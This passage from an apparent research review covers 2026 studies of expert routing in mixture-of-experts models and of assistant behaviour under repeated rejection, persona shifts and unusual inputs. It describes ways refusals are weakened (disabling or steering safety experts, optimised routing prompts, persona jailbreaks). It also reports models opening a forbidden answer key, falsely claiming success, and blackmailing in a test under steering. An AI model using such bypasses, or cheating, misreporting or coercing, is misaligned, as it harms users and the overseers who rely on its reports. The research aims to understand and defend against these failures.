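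The split can also be made another way. If the routing term used the new hidden state, it would be −0.6 in the example above and the content term would be 1.6. In the seven models, the two versions of the routing term had almost the same length but pointed in noticeably different directions, and the researchers tested only one of them on predictions. The result is also limited to worked examples, which influence a model mainly through the information they contain. A long run of one token adds little information and concentrates routing strongly, so routing could account for a larger share of its effect.

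Routing can also shift with almost no consequence, as it does in Beyonder-4x7B. This model combines four variants of the same dense model, and its router was not trained together with them. Its expert weights moved about as much as in other models, but the routing term was only about 1% of the layer's output. Caruzzo and colleagues attribute this to the experts computing nearly the same thing.

### Forcing tokens onto a chosen path

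The opposite approach is to leave the prompt alone and choose the experts. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using expert paths that they took from the model itself:

1. They picked a few tokens that express a concept or a role, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion.
2. They ran these tokens through the model and noted each one's highest-scoring expert in every layer.
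3. The most common of these experts in each layer became that layer's target, and the targets together formed the path.
4. While the model generated text, they added a constant, usually 8, to the target's router score in each steered layer, usually layers 16–31. The router then picked its top eight as usual.

Steering does not change the hidden state that enters the first steered layer, so any effect must start with which experts are chosen and how they are weighted. For comparison, the researchers gave the same bonus to one random expert per layer.

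A bonus of 8 is very large. It gave a steered target about 96% of the mixture, leaving 4% for the other seven experts, whereas the highest-scoring expert normally has about 42%. Most natural routing shifts don't give a single expert so large a share. Bandarkar and colleagues used a milder intervention in their multilingual work, raising an expert's score only to the highest score the router had given any expert for that token.

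### Formats that sustain themselves

A colon can introduce a type in Python code, as in "total: int", or separate hours from minutes. The model normally routes these two uses along different paths. When Athmaram and colleagues steered code colons onto the clock-time path in layers 8–39, the model stopped writing types and wrote strings of digits. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output's characters. With a random path, the share was 1.8%.

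The researchers describe this as a 44-fold increase over the random path. The ninefold increase over the unsteered model is a better measure of the change, because the random path itself suppressed digits. The published examples are also mostly long runs of digits, such as "188108824081", rather than recognizable times, so the path evidently promoted digits more than the idea of a clock.

To see whether the format sustains itself, they steered only some of the 12 tokens the model generated:

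| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| Fifth onwards | 0.41 |
| All 12 | 0.79 |

If steering turned the first four tokens into digits and had no effect on later tokens, the share would be about 0.39, assuming all tokens are equally long. The measured share was 0.60, so digits continued after steering stopped. Under the same assumptions, steering only the first token would give a share of 0.16. The measured share was 0.21, so a single digit sustained the format only slightly.

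Steering that started at the fifth token had less effect than steering the first four, even though it covered twice as many tokens. By then the model had already written some code, which may have made it more likely to continue with code. Both results fit Yan and colleagues' finding that tokens in the context raise the probability of similar text. A brief change of route can therefore still affect the output after routing returns to normal, because the words it produced remain in the context.

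### Concepts that move probabilities but hardly reach the text

For concepts, Athmaram and colleagues built paths from Chinese words and measured the effect on English words, so that it couldn't come from repeating the same tokens. They steered 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", onto the religion path. English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as with a random path, and words on a held-out second list 12.4 times as probable. The religion path also had a larger effect than any of 30 different random paths. The money path made money words 3.6 times as probable, but not those on its second list.

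The generated text barely changed. Money words made up about 1% of it, no more than with a random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that concept words, unlike digits, don't reinforce themselves. However, they tested partial steering only for digits, and the much weaker effect of steering toward concepts may by itself explain much of the difference. With the same layers and the same bonus, steering raised religion words from 0.12% to 0.83% of the next-token probability but brought clock-time tokens to 46%. At 0.83% per token, only about 15% of 20-token texts would contain a religion word.

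Of the nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly and law responded weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. The nature path even raised religion words and lowered nature words. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor how distinct they were from other words explained the difference.

The effect depends on which experts are used as well as their weight. When the researchers set the weight of the religion experts near the weight the router normally gives its top choice, religion words became 3.45 times as probable as in the unsteered model, with a wide 95% interval of 1.44 to 9.82. The increase was not statistically significant on the second word list. The effect disappeared at an equal share of the mixture (one-eighth). Random experts did not make religion words more probable at any weight tested.

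### Other models and the removal of experts

The concept results varied widely between models. The table shows the probability of religion words on the religion path relative to a random path, and how many of six concepts had their own path.

| Model | Experts per token | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
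| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that a concept responds to steering if it has its own path. Their table gives little support for this. OLMoE has a separate path for every concept but hardly responded to steering, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three separate paths and responded clearly.

Format steering at first failed in OLMoE. Unlike Qwen3, OLMoE doesn't rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1, so the bonus also raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. After the researchers restored the normal total, digits rose from 4% to 28% of the output, but only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The unmodified model gave the steered text's tokens a typical probability of 1 in 365, compared with about 1 in 2 for its own text. Routing therefore affects format in OLMoE too, but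 the effect is weak and the steered text is unnatural.

These experiments show that forcing a path can produce an effect, but not whether the model depends on that path in ordinary use. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert that the router had chosen on its own, the probability of religion words fell by 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert (95% interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24). Other experts may compensate for a single missing one.

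Some effects are larger. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest shift the paper reports for a single removal, so it doesn't indicate the usual effect.

### Random changes of route

Steering pushes every token in a chosen direction. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead changed routes at random, by adding noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while keeping the preceding text the same. As the noise grew, more experts changed, the next token that was originally most probable fell in rank, and the 20 most probable tokens overlapped less with the original 20.

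Routing noise also made whole responses to the same prompt more varied, much as raising the sampling temperature does by making improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. But for the same amount of variety, unrestricted routing noise often gave less accurate answers than temperature did, so some of the new routes were evidently worse than the originals.

He and colleagues wanted useful variety for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. With noise of 0.8 and no limits on which experts could change, average accuracy after training was only about 32%. Always keeping the top four experts and choosing the other four from the next 16 gave 42.1% at a noise level of 0.4, compared with 39.7% for comparable training without noise. These figures include the effects of training, so they don't measure the immediate effect of a changed route.

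The effect also depended on which layers were changed. Noise affected responses more in the last layers than in the first ones, while the forced paths of Athmaram and colleagues worked best in the middle layers. When noise is added late, few layers remain to reduce its effect. A consistent change in the middle layers may instead give later layers something to build on, but neither group tested this explanation.

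### Information in the route that the model doesn't follow

Even if routing contains information about an answer, the model may not use it. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested this by having nine MoE models judge the last step of worked solutions. There were 290 pairs of solutions, and the last step was correct in one solution of each pair and wrong in the other. In the eight models where it was tried, a simple classifier given the router scores for one correct and one wrong step could tell which was wrong 80–88% of the time.

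They then kept the text fixed and replaced the router scores for the step in every MoE layer with scores recorded from the other member of the pair. This changed 6–23% of verdicts, depending on the model, while random changes of the same size changed 3–11%. Routing therefore affected the judgement, but this didn't show whether routes from a wrong step made the model more inclined to answer "incorrect". To test that, they took routes from a correct and a wrong solution to another problem and inserted each into the same text. They detected a difference in only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and that result may be due to chance because they tested nine models without correcting for multiple tests.

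In eight of the nine models, replacing the hidden state itself at one layer and one token did shift the verdict according to whether the source step was correct, so the method can detect such an effect. In most of these models, the information that guides the verdict seems to be mainly in the hidden state, while a foreign route disturbs the verdict but carries little information about correctness.

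### Subject, wording and refusal

If a changed route caused refusals, a model should use different experts when it refuses a request than when it complies. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RARE* by giving three models a harmful request and supplying either a refusal or a compliant answer. They ranked the experts by average routing weight over the answer and counted how many of the top eight the two versions shared. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests.

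| Model | Same request, refusal and compliance | Different requests, both refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

The same request activated nearly the same experts even when the answers were opposite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing follows the subject of the request much more than the model's behaviour. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It describes experts by the text that activates them, and in 80% of cases an expert didn't run at all on prompts written for other experts in its layer.

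The averages may hide an important difference, because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. If the model used different experts for only those words, a ranking over the whole answer would hardly change. The researchers also supplied the answers, so the experiment did not test whether the models would refuse or comply. Zhang and colleagues note that some experts may still be associated with particular behaviours.

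Their other comparisons don't separate subject from wording. Routing diverged by 0.01 (where 0 means identical) between a coding request and the same request with a prefix meant to provoke a refusal, and by 0.41 between coding and translation requests. But the first pair had the same words in the body of the request. The coding and translation requests had different words and perhaps different languages, since the translation requests came from a Cherokee–English collection. Routing for harmful requests and their harmless rewrites diverged by 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs, but the rewrites kept most of the original wording. Similar hidden states get similar router scores, so shared words alone could produce much of this pattern.

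A change in an MoE model's behaviour does not prove that its routing changed, because behaviour can also change when the router scores are protected from the intervention. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered hidden states only in directions that have no direct effect on the router's scores, and corrected later routers in selected layers. Average accuracy across six models rose from 41.0% to 58.6% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

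*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares expert use on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. Of the 256 experts across Mixtral's layers, 216 showed no clear difference in use between the two groups, 22 ran more on the benign prompts and 18 ran more on the harmful ones. The separation is modest, and with only ten prompts per group, some of the 40 differences probably come from the topics or wording of individual prompts.

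Siddiky also switched off five experts associated with benign prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 with one choice of experts and from 34 to 22 with another. The unmodified model's count differed by ten between the two runs, about as much as the supposed effect. Comparing answers request by request gives firmer evidence. With the second choice, the model switched from refusing to complying on 15 requests and from complying to refusing on only three, which would rarely happen by chance. But the study didn't switch off five random experts for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain the drop.

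Two existing methods also target experts linked to safety. SAFEx switches these experts off, and SteerMoE adjusts router scores to promote or suppress them. When Zhang and colleagues ran both on six models, including Mixtral, the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8.9% to 32.0% with SAFEx and to 46.3% with SteerMoE. Routing may not explain all of this increase. SAFEx also cut average accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 77.8% to 50.1%, which suggests it damaged the models more generally, and the SteerMoE runs added a jailbreak prompt, a text written to get around a model's refusals.

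*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts optimised to shift routing weakened refusals in seven MoE models. The result doesn't show how much of this effect came from routing, because the optimisation also directly discouraged refusal wording, and any added text changes the hidden states.

### Which behaviours the evidence ties to routing

The best evidence that a changed route changes what a model says concerns output format in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Forcing its route made the model write digits instead of code, and the effect of a brief push lasted after the steering stopped. OLMoE showed a weaker effect. Under a natural change of prompt, routing also affects next-token predictions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but a random disturbance of equal size has much of the same effect. Routing can change judgements about mathematical steps in all nine models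 that Du and colleagues tested, though usually without making those judgements follow the correctness of the source. The effect on topic is mostly limited to small probabilities of a few concepts. Interventions on selected experts have weakened refusal in six models, including Mixtral, but general damage to the model or an added prompt could account for some of this.

None of these experiments used long repetition, glitch tokens or random strings, so they don't show whether the routing shifts from such inputs affect behaviour. Using the method of Caruzzo and colleagues, a researcher could ask the model the same question after one token repeated many times and after ordinary text of equal length, then split the change at the question's tokens into a routing term and a content term. Adding each term separately to the run with ordinary text would show how much of any change in the answer passes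 through the experts.

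## How assistants behave under repetitive tasks and unusual prompts

The convergence theorem doesn't cover most repetitive use of an assistant, because people usually repeat a task rather than a single token. A recurring format can still reinforce itself, however. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had become erratic after hundreds of identical requests, but one case isn't enough to tell whether repetition was the cause. Controlled experiments have used far fewer repeats and found milder effects, and in most of them someone also kept rejecting the model's work.

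### One summary, revised again and again

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt told the model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. The researchers varied four factors independently:

| Factor | Conditions |
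|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that weak performers might be shut down and replaced |

These make 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. After the task, the model answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AI models.

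The type of work mattered most. After many revisions, the models expressed less faith in the system, and their support rose most for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality and more likely to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini didn't show these additional changes.

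The average shift was 2–5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was largest in Sonnet, at about 0.6, which the researchers call medium to large by the usual convention. That convention comes from studies of people, who differ a great deal from one another. Here the standard deviation measures how much one model's answers vary between sessions, which may be very little. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 of a point, the standard deviation of its answers was only 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.6 means that a random session with many revisions would show less faith in the system than a random easy session about two times in three.

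Unfair pay and a curt manager, the conditions most like mistreatment in the ordinary sense, made no large difference, which surprised the researchers. Some press accounts give a different impression. ThePrint reported that "mistreated" agents had turned to Marxism, and *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) described simulated bad working conditions. These accounts are accurate only if mistreatment includes the repeated rejections.

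Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Sonnet's sessions came from three separate runs, which makes a chance result less likely, but the same team designed all three runs and used the same survey.

### Repetition or rejection

The experiment can't show that repetitive work caused the shift. In the sessions with many revisions, the manager rejected adequate summaries and said only that they still didn't fully meet the rubric. In the easy sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. The two conditions differ in the number of turns, the length of the conversation, the number of rejections and the usefulness of the feedback. Hall and colleagues didn't include a condition with repetitive work but no rejection, such as summarising six different documents and having each summary accepted at once.

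The nearest controlled test of rejection is in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or quitting. Across 72 scenarios, with three attempts at each, the model misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections.

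The number of turns was the same, so a longer conversation can't by itself explain the difference. Almost all of the difference came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. The effect didn't extend to everything the model did, since it was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors after rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues don't report a comparison between seven neutral turns and none, which would be needed to test repetition alone.

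Rejection also changed the tone of the replies. On everyday requests, four rejections raised Gemma's frustration score, as judged by another model, from 0.33 to 4.58 out of 10. The score rose in all 12 scenarios. It fell back to almost zero after a single neutral turn, so a long series of rejections doesn't necessarily change a model's tone permanently. Gemma's scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated for longer.

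In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected the answers of nine models and scored 4,000 responses from each for negative emotion. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B contained strong negative emotion, defined as a score of at least 5, compared with fewer than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth.

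Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the calm models. Sonnet wrote almost nothing that sounded distressed when a user rejected its answers, although it shifted most in the political survey. These results are compatible because the tasks differed, but they suggest that stated attitudes and emotional language are separate behaviours and that measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

Post-training seems to account for much of the difference between model families. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed distress at similar rates before post-training, but afterwards Gemma expressed more and the other two less. When Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of examples to train Gemma to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones, the share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. This suggests that repeated rejection doesn't inevitably lead a model to express frustration.

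### Output that becomes input

A model starts each new conversation with the same weights, so any change caused by earlier text should disappear once that text is no longer in the prompt. To carry information between sessions, many systems have an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) write notes for later use. These notes are self-produced input, meaning text that a model wrote and later reads as part of its prompt.

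In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked each model to imagine saving a brief note for a future instance of itself in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini wrote that the reader should look for ways to object and otherwise "simply execute the task as given". The researchers then gave the notes to models in new sessions with easy work. On average, models given a note from a session with many revisions again expressed more radical attitudes than those given a note from an easy session.

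The researchers call the follow-up preliminary. It shows that a few paragraphs can carry an effect between sessions, but not that anything besides their content persists. A person's description of the same unfair manager might have the same effect. Giving models the same facts in a neutral note would help separate the effect of the events from the effect of how the first model described them.

The same process happens within a single conversation, where each reply becomes part of the context for the next. An apologetic reply makes another more likely, just as a short run of digits kept Qwen3-30B-A3B writing digits after researchers had stopped steering its experts. After seven rejections and seven apologies, it is hard to tell whether the user's words or the model's own caused the eighth apology.

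Jhaveri and colleagues partly separated the effect of the weights from that of the preceding text by having several fine-tuned versions of Gemma continue exact copies of the original model's conversations. One version had been trained on its own correct solutions with neutral commentary and on error-finding exercises. It misbehaved in 48% of cases, compared with 65% for the original, so the weights matter even when the preceding text is identical. But this version also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to rejection. To measure the influence of the model's own earlier replies, the researchers would have to keep the user's rejections and replace the model's frustrated replies with calm ones.

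### Finding a direction for the assistant character

Persona drift is a chat model's movement away from its usual assistant character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Under each instruction the model answered 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
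2. A second model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the hidden states in a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave a vector for each role.
4. They computed a vector for the model's normal character in the same way and subtracted the average of the role vectors from it.

This difference is called the Assistant Axis. It is close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That direction runs from roles such as consultant, analyst and reviewer at one end to ghost, hermit and bard at the other.

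Steering experiments support this interpretation. When Lu and colleagues pushed hidden states away from the assistant end of the axis, the models took on assigned identities more readily. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when playing an economist. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a villain.

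The axis captures only part of what the hidden states represent. All the directions of persona variation together account for 19–34% of the variance in those states during ordinary chat, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

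Replies were furthest from the assistant end after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its existence feels like, asked for a specific literary voice or disclosed something painful. The model stayed in its usual position when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice.

A numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. These figures fit a model that mostly responds to the latest message, rather than one that gradually wears down, as the word "drift" suggests. The position can still move steadily over a conversation if the messages become steadily more personal. The simulated users were also responding to the model's earlier replies, so the figures don't fully separate the effect of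 the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant end leads to harm. They had Qwen, Gemma or Llama play a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave such answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role, and a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

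### Limiting activations along the axis

Activation capping keeps a hidden state from moving too far from the assistant end. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of the hidden state $h$ along it and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $\tau = 5$, a hidden state at position 3 moves to 5 by having $2v$ added, while one at position 7 stays where it is. Only the component along the axis changes.

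Lu and colleagues applied the rule to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a persona, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

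Capping also prevented harm in simulated conversations without a jailbreak. In one, Llama came to present itself as a distressed user's romantic companion and then encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm. With capping, it did not encourage those thoughts. These are selected cases, but they are important because capping changed the model's activations while the user's messages stayed the same.

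Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range. But the best threshold was close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so capping must also alter many ordinary replies, unless they cluster very tightly or mostly lie above that average. The benchmark results suggest this does little damage to the skills they test.

### Whether a repetitive loop causes drift

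None of the four kinds of conversation consisted of a single repeated request, and none lasted longer than 15 turns, so the claim that a repetitive loop causes persona drift is only an inference.

The evidence leans against drift during ordinary tasks. Short, well-defined requests were among the messages that kept models near the assistant end, and the latest message had the most effect on a model's position. The hundredth request to format a table should therefore leave the model about where the first one did. Requests for revision also kept models near the assistant end, which makes drift a less obvious explanation for the survey results of Hall and colleagues. But the users in Lu's conversations said what they wanted changed, for example that a sentence had too many buzzwords, while the manager of Worker C gave no reasons.

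Hundreds of identical messages may be different, because hardly any human user sends them. If the model began to comment on how strange this was, its comments would accumulate in the context and could turn a routine task into a conversation about the model itself. This is speculation, but a researcher could easily test it by sending one of the three models the same request 200 times in one conversation and 200 different requests of the same difficulty in another, then comparing the model's positions along the axis.

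### One sentence about a drug

Some unusual prompts ask a model to pretend. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) told GPT-5-mini in a single sentence that it was under the influence of LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis, then asked it 100 multiple-choice science questions per condition. The instructions required a final line with the letter of the answer, and a response without one counted as wrong. The last column below excludes those responses.

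| Prompt | Correct | No letter given | Correct among answers with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober control | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Even if the answers with a letter had stayed as accurate as in the control, the extra answers without one would have caused 63–81% of each loss in accuracy. Doudkin also found that the model often began to reason correctly but never named an option. The prompts therefore mainly disrupted the answer format. Among answers with a letter, only the alcohol prompt produced an accuracy gap clearly larger than chance would explain.

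Even that gap may not reflect worse reasoning. The scoring program accepted either a line in the required format or the first option letter it found, so it could have counted the "A" at the start of a rambling sentence as an answer. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%. The control is also odd, since it missed 21 letters with no drug in the prompt. The 300-token limit may have cut off some answers, because GPT-5-mini produces hidden reasoning before its visible reply.

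The experiment measured only outputs. It shows that one sentence can make a model write like a drunk person who forgets to finish, which is roughly what the model was instructed to do. A useful control would assign the model an equally chatty character who has not taken a drug.

### Inputs optimised to please or repel

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) takes a more systematic approach to unusual inputs. Its researchers, led by Richard Ren, first measured which conversations models prefer. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the procedure, they placed two transcripts in a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they estimated a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each kind of conversation. In the standard form of this method, the probability that a model prefers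 A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Debugging code scored +0.70 and tedious tasks −0.33. If both had a spread of 1, a model would choose debugging about 77% of the time.

Tedious tasks scored below the point the researchers treat as neutral, but far above the −1.63 for an attempted jailbreak. Nonsensical input scored −0.04, which is almost neutral. These scores describe a model's judgement of a transcript, so they don't show that a tedious conversation makes the model work differently afterwards.

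The researchers then reversed the procedure to search for inputs that would get extreme scores. They named the preferred ones euphorics and the aversive ones dysphorics. For images, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent. The results look like static to people, but the models described kittens, smiling families and gardens in the euphoric images, and distorted faces and blood in the dysphoric ones.

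*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, reports that random static started with a score near −2 in Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, meaning it was mildly aversive before the researchers optimised it. Its score passed that of the best natural image after about 75 optimisation steps and levelled off near +4.5. Strangeness alone didn't produce the effect, and an image optimised for one model did little or nothing to another, so euphorics are a poor guide to how a model reacts to odd text that nobody designed for it.

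The images affected more than the score they had been optimised for. Models rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7, up from 5.3, and wrote more positive text. In another test, models chose repeatedly among four options without being told that one led to euphoric images. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked that option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Scores on five standard benchmarks didn't drop meaningfully, so the images hadn't simply confused the models. Offering euphoric images as a reward increased compliance with unsafe requests, usually by less than five percentage points.

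The researchers also trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in 12 open models. The probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices. Since a model computes its choice from its hidden states, those states had to contain some information about the preference. The probes show that a simple formula can extract this information, but not that the preference acts like a mood. Williams argues that such tests don't distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from a preference, a value judgement or role-play.

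### Changing the hidden state instead of the prompt

Drug prompts and optimised images change a model's activations through its input. At a hackathon in 2026, researchers gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B tools to change their activations directly, by adding any of 40 steering vectors to their own hidden states. The vectors had names such as "focused", "melancholic" and "lsd".

In a placebo condition the tools did nothing, yet the models often wrote as if they were intoxicated. The drug's name was enough to prompt this, as it probably was in Doudkin's experiment. A model's own description of an altered state is therefore very weak evidence that its activations are unusual.

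Real steering left information that was not in the text. In one test, the researchers hid the vector's name, did not let the model write anything while the vector was active, and then asked it which of ten vectors had been used. Qwen3-32B assigned up to 14 percentage points more probability to the correct option when it could attend to the steered tokens than when the researchers had removed the steering from them, though its accuracy was still modest.

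The models never used the tools on ordinary mathematics problems unless the instructions required it. When a user rejected five answers in a row, Qwen3-8B used the tools in up to 68% of conversations if the rejections were sarcastic, and in about 10% if they were neutral. In the Worker C sessions, by contrast, the manager's manner had hardly mattered.

### Role-play, suspicion of a test and altered activations

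Hall and colleagues think role-play best describes their result. Their prompt contains an arbitrary manager, a worker who has no say and a survey about unions. In much human writing, the worker in such a story becomes discontented, and a model trained to predict text can continue the story the same way without any lasting change in its preferences. This account also explains why notes about working conditions were enough to bring the attitudes back. If it is correct, a model should shift about as much after reading someone else's transcript, provided the survey asks it to answer in character. Nobody has tested this with the Worker C task.

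The models may also have recognised that they were in an experiment. Hall and colleagues saw clear signs of this in some of the text that the models wrote. Recognition could explain a difference between two conditions only if it was more common in one of them. It could have been more common in sessions where the manager rejected good work six times without giving a reason, because such a manager is implausible. A model that guesses the purpose of the study may give the answers that the researchers seem to want. Counting remarks about being tested in each condition would help to check this, but the count would miss cases where a model detects a test without mentioning it.

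Jhaveri and colleagues found that after seven rejections, activation probes for frustration and desperation in Gemma 3 27B read 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations higher. Each additional standard deviation on either probe multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, after adjustment for the number of rejections. Taken at face value, the rise in the desperation reading would lift a misbehaviour rate of 49% to about 59%, which is less than the 65% they observed. The judge's score for how frustrated the reply sounded didn't predict misbehaviour, so the probes gave information about misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the reply's tone.

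Their attempt to show that these states cause the misbehaviour failed. Steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by four percentage points, about as much as steering it in a random direction. The steering was slight, so this is weak evidence against a causal role. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with stronger steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that shifted most in the political survey. Steering it towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. The experiment shows that artificially increasing an activation can change behaviour, but not whether several rounds of revision increase it by a similar amount.

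Role-play and an activation shift are compatible explanations, because a model that plays a character must represent it somehow. Lu and colleagues built their axis from role-play. Williams points out that the Anthropic researchers found no distinct representation for the assistant's own emotions. The model used the same directions for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. A high reading on a desperation probe could therefore come from any desperate speaker in the conversation.

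Researchers could test whether persona drift explains the shift in survey answers by repeating the Worker C task in Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B with and without activation capping. If the answers shifted equally in both versions, movement along the Assistant Axis wouldn't be the cause. If capping removed the shift without also changing the answers after easy work, persona drift would become a serious explanation.

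Changes in expert routing can't explain the results of Jhaveri and Lu, because Gemma 3 27B and the three models with an Assistant Axis are dense models. Routing might have its own effect in an MoE model, but none of these studies recorded which experts ran.
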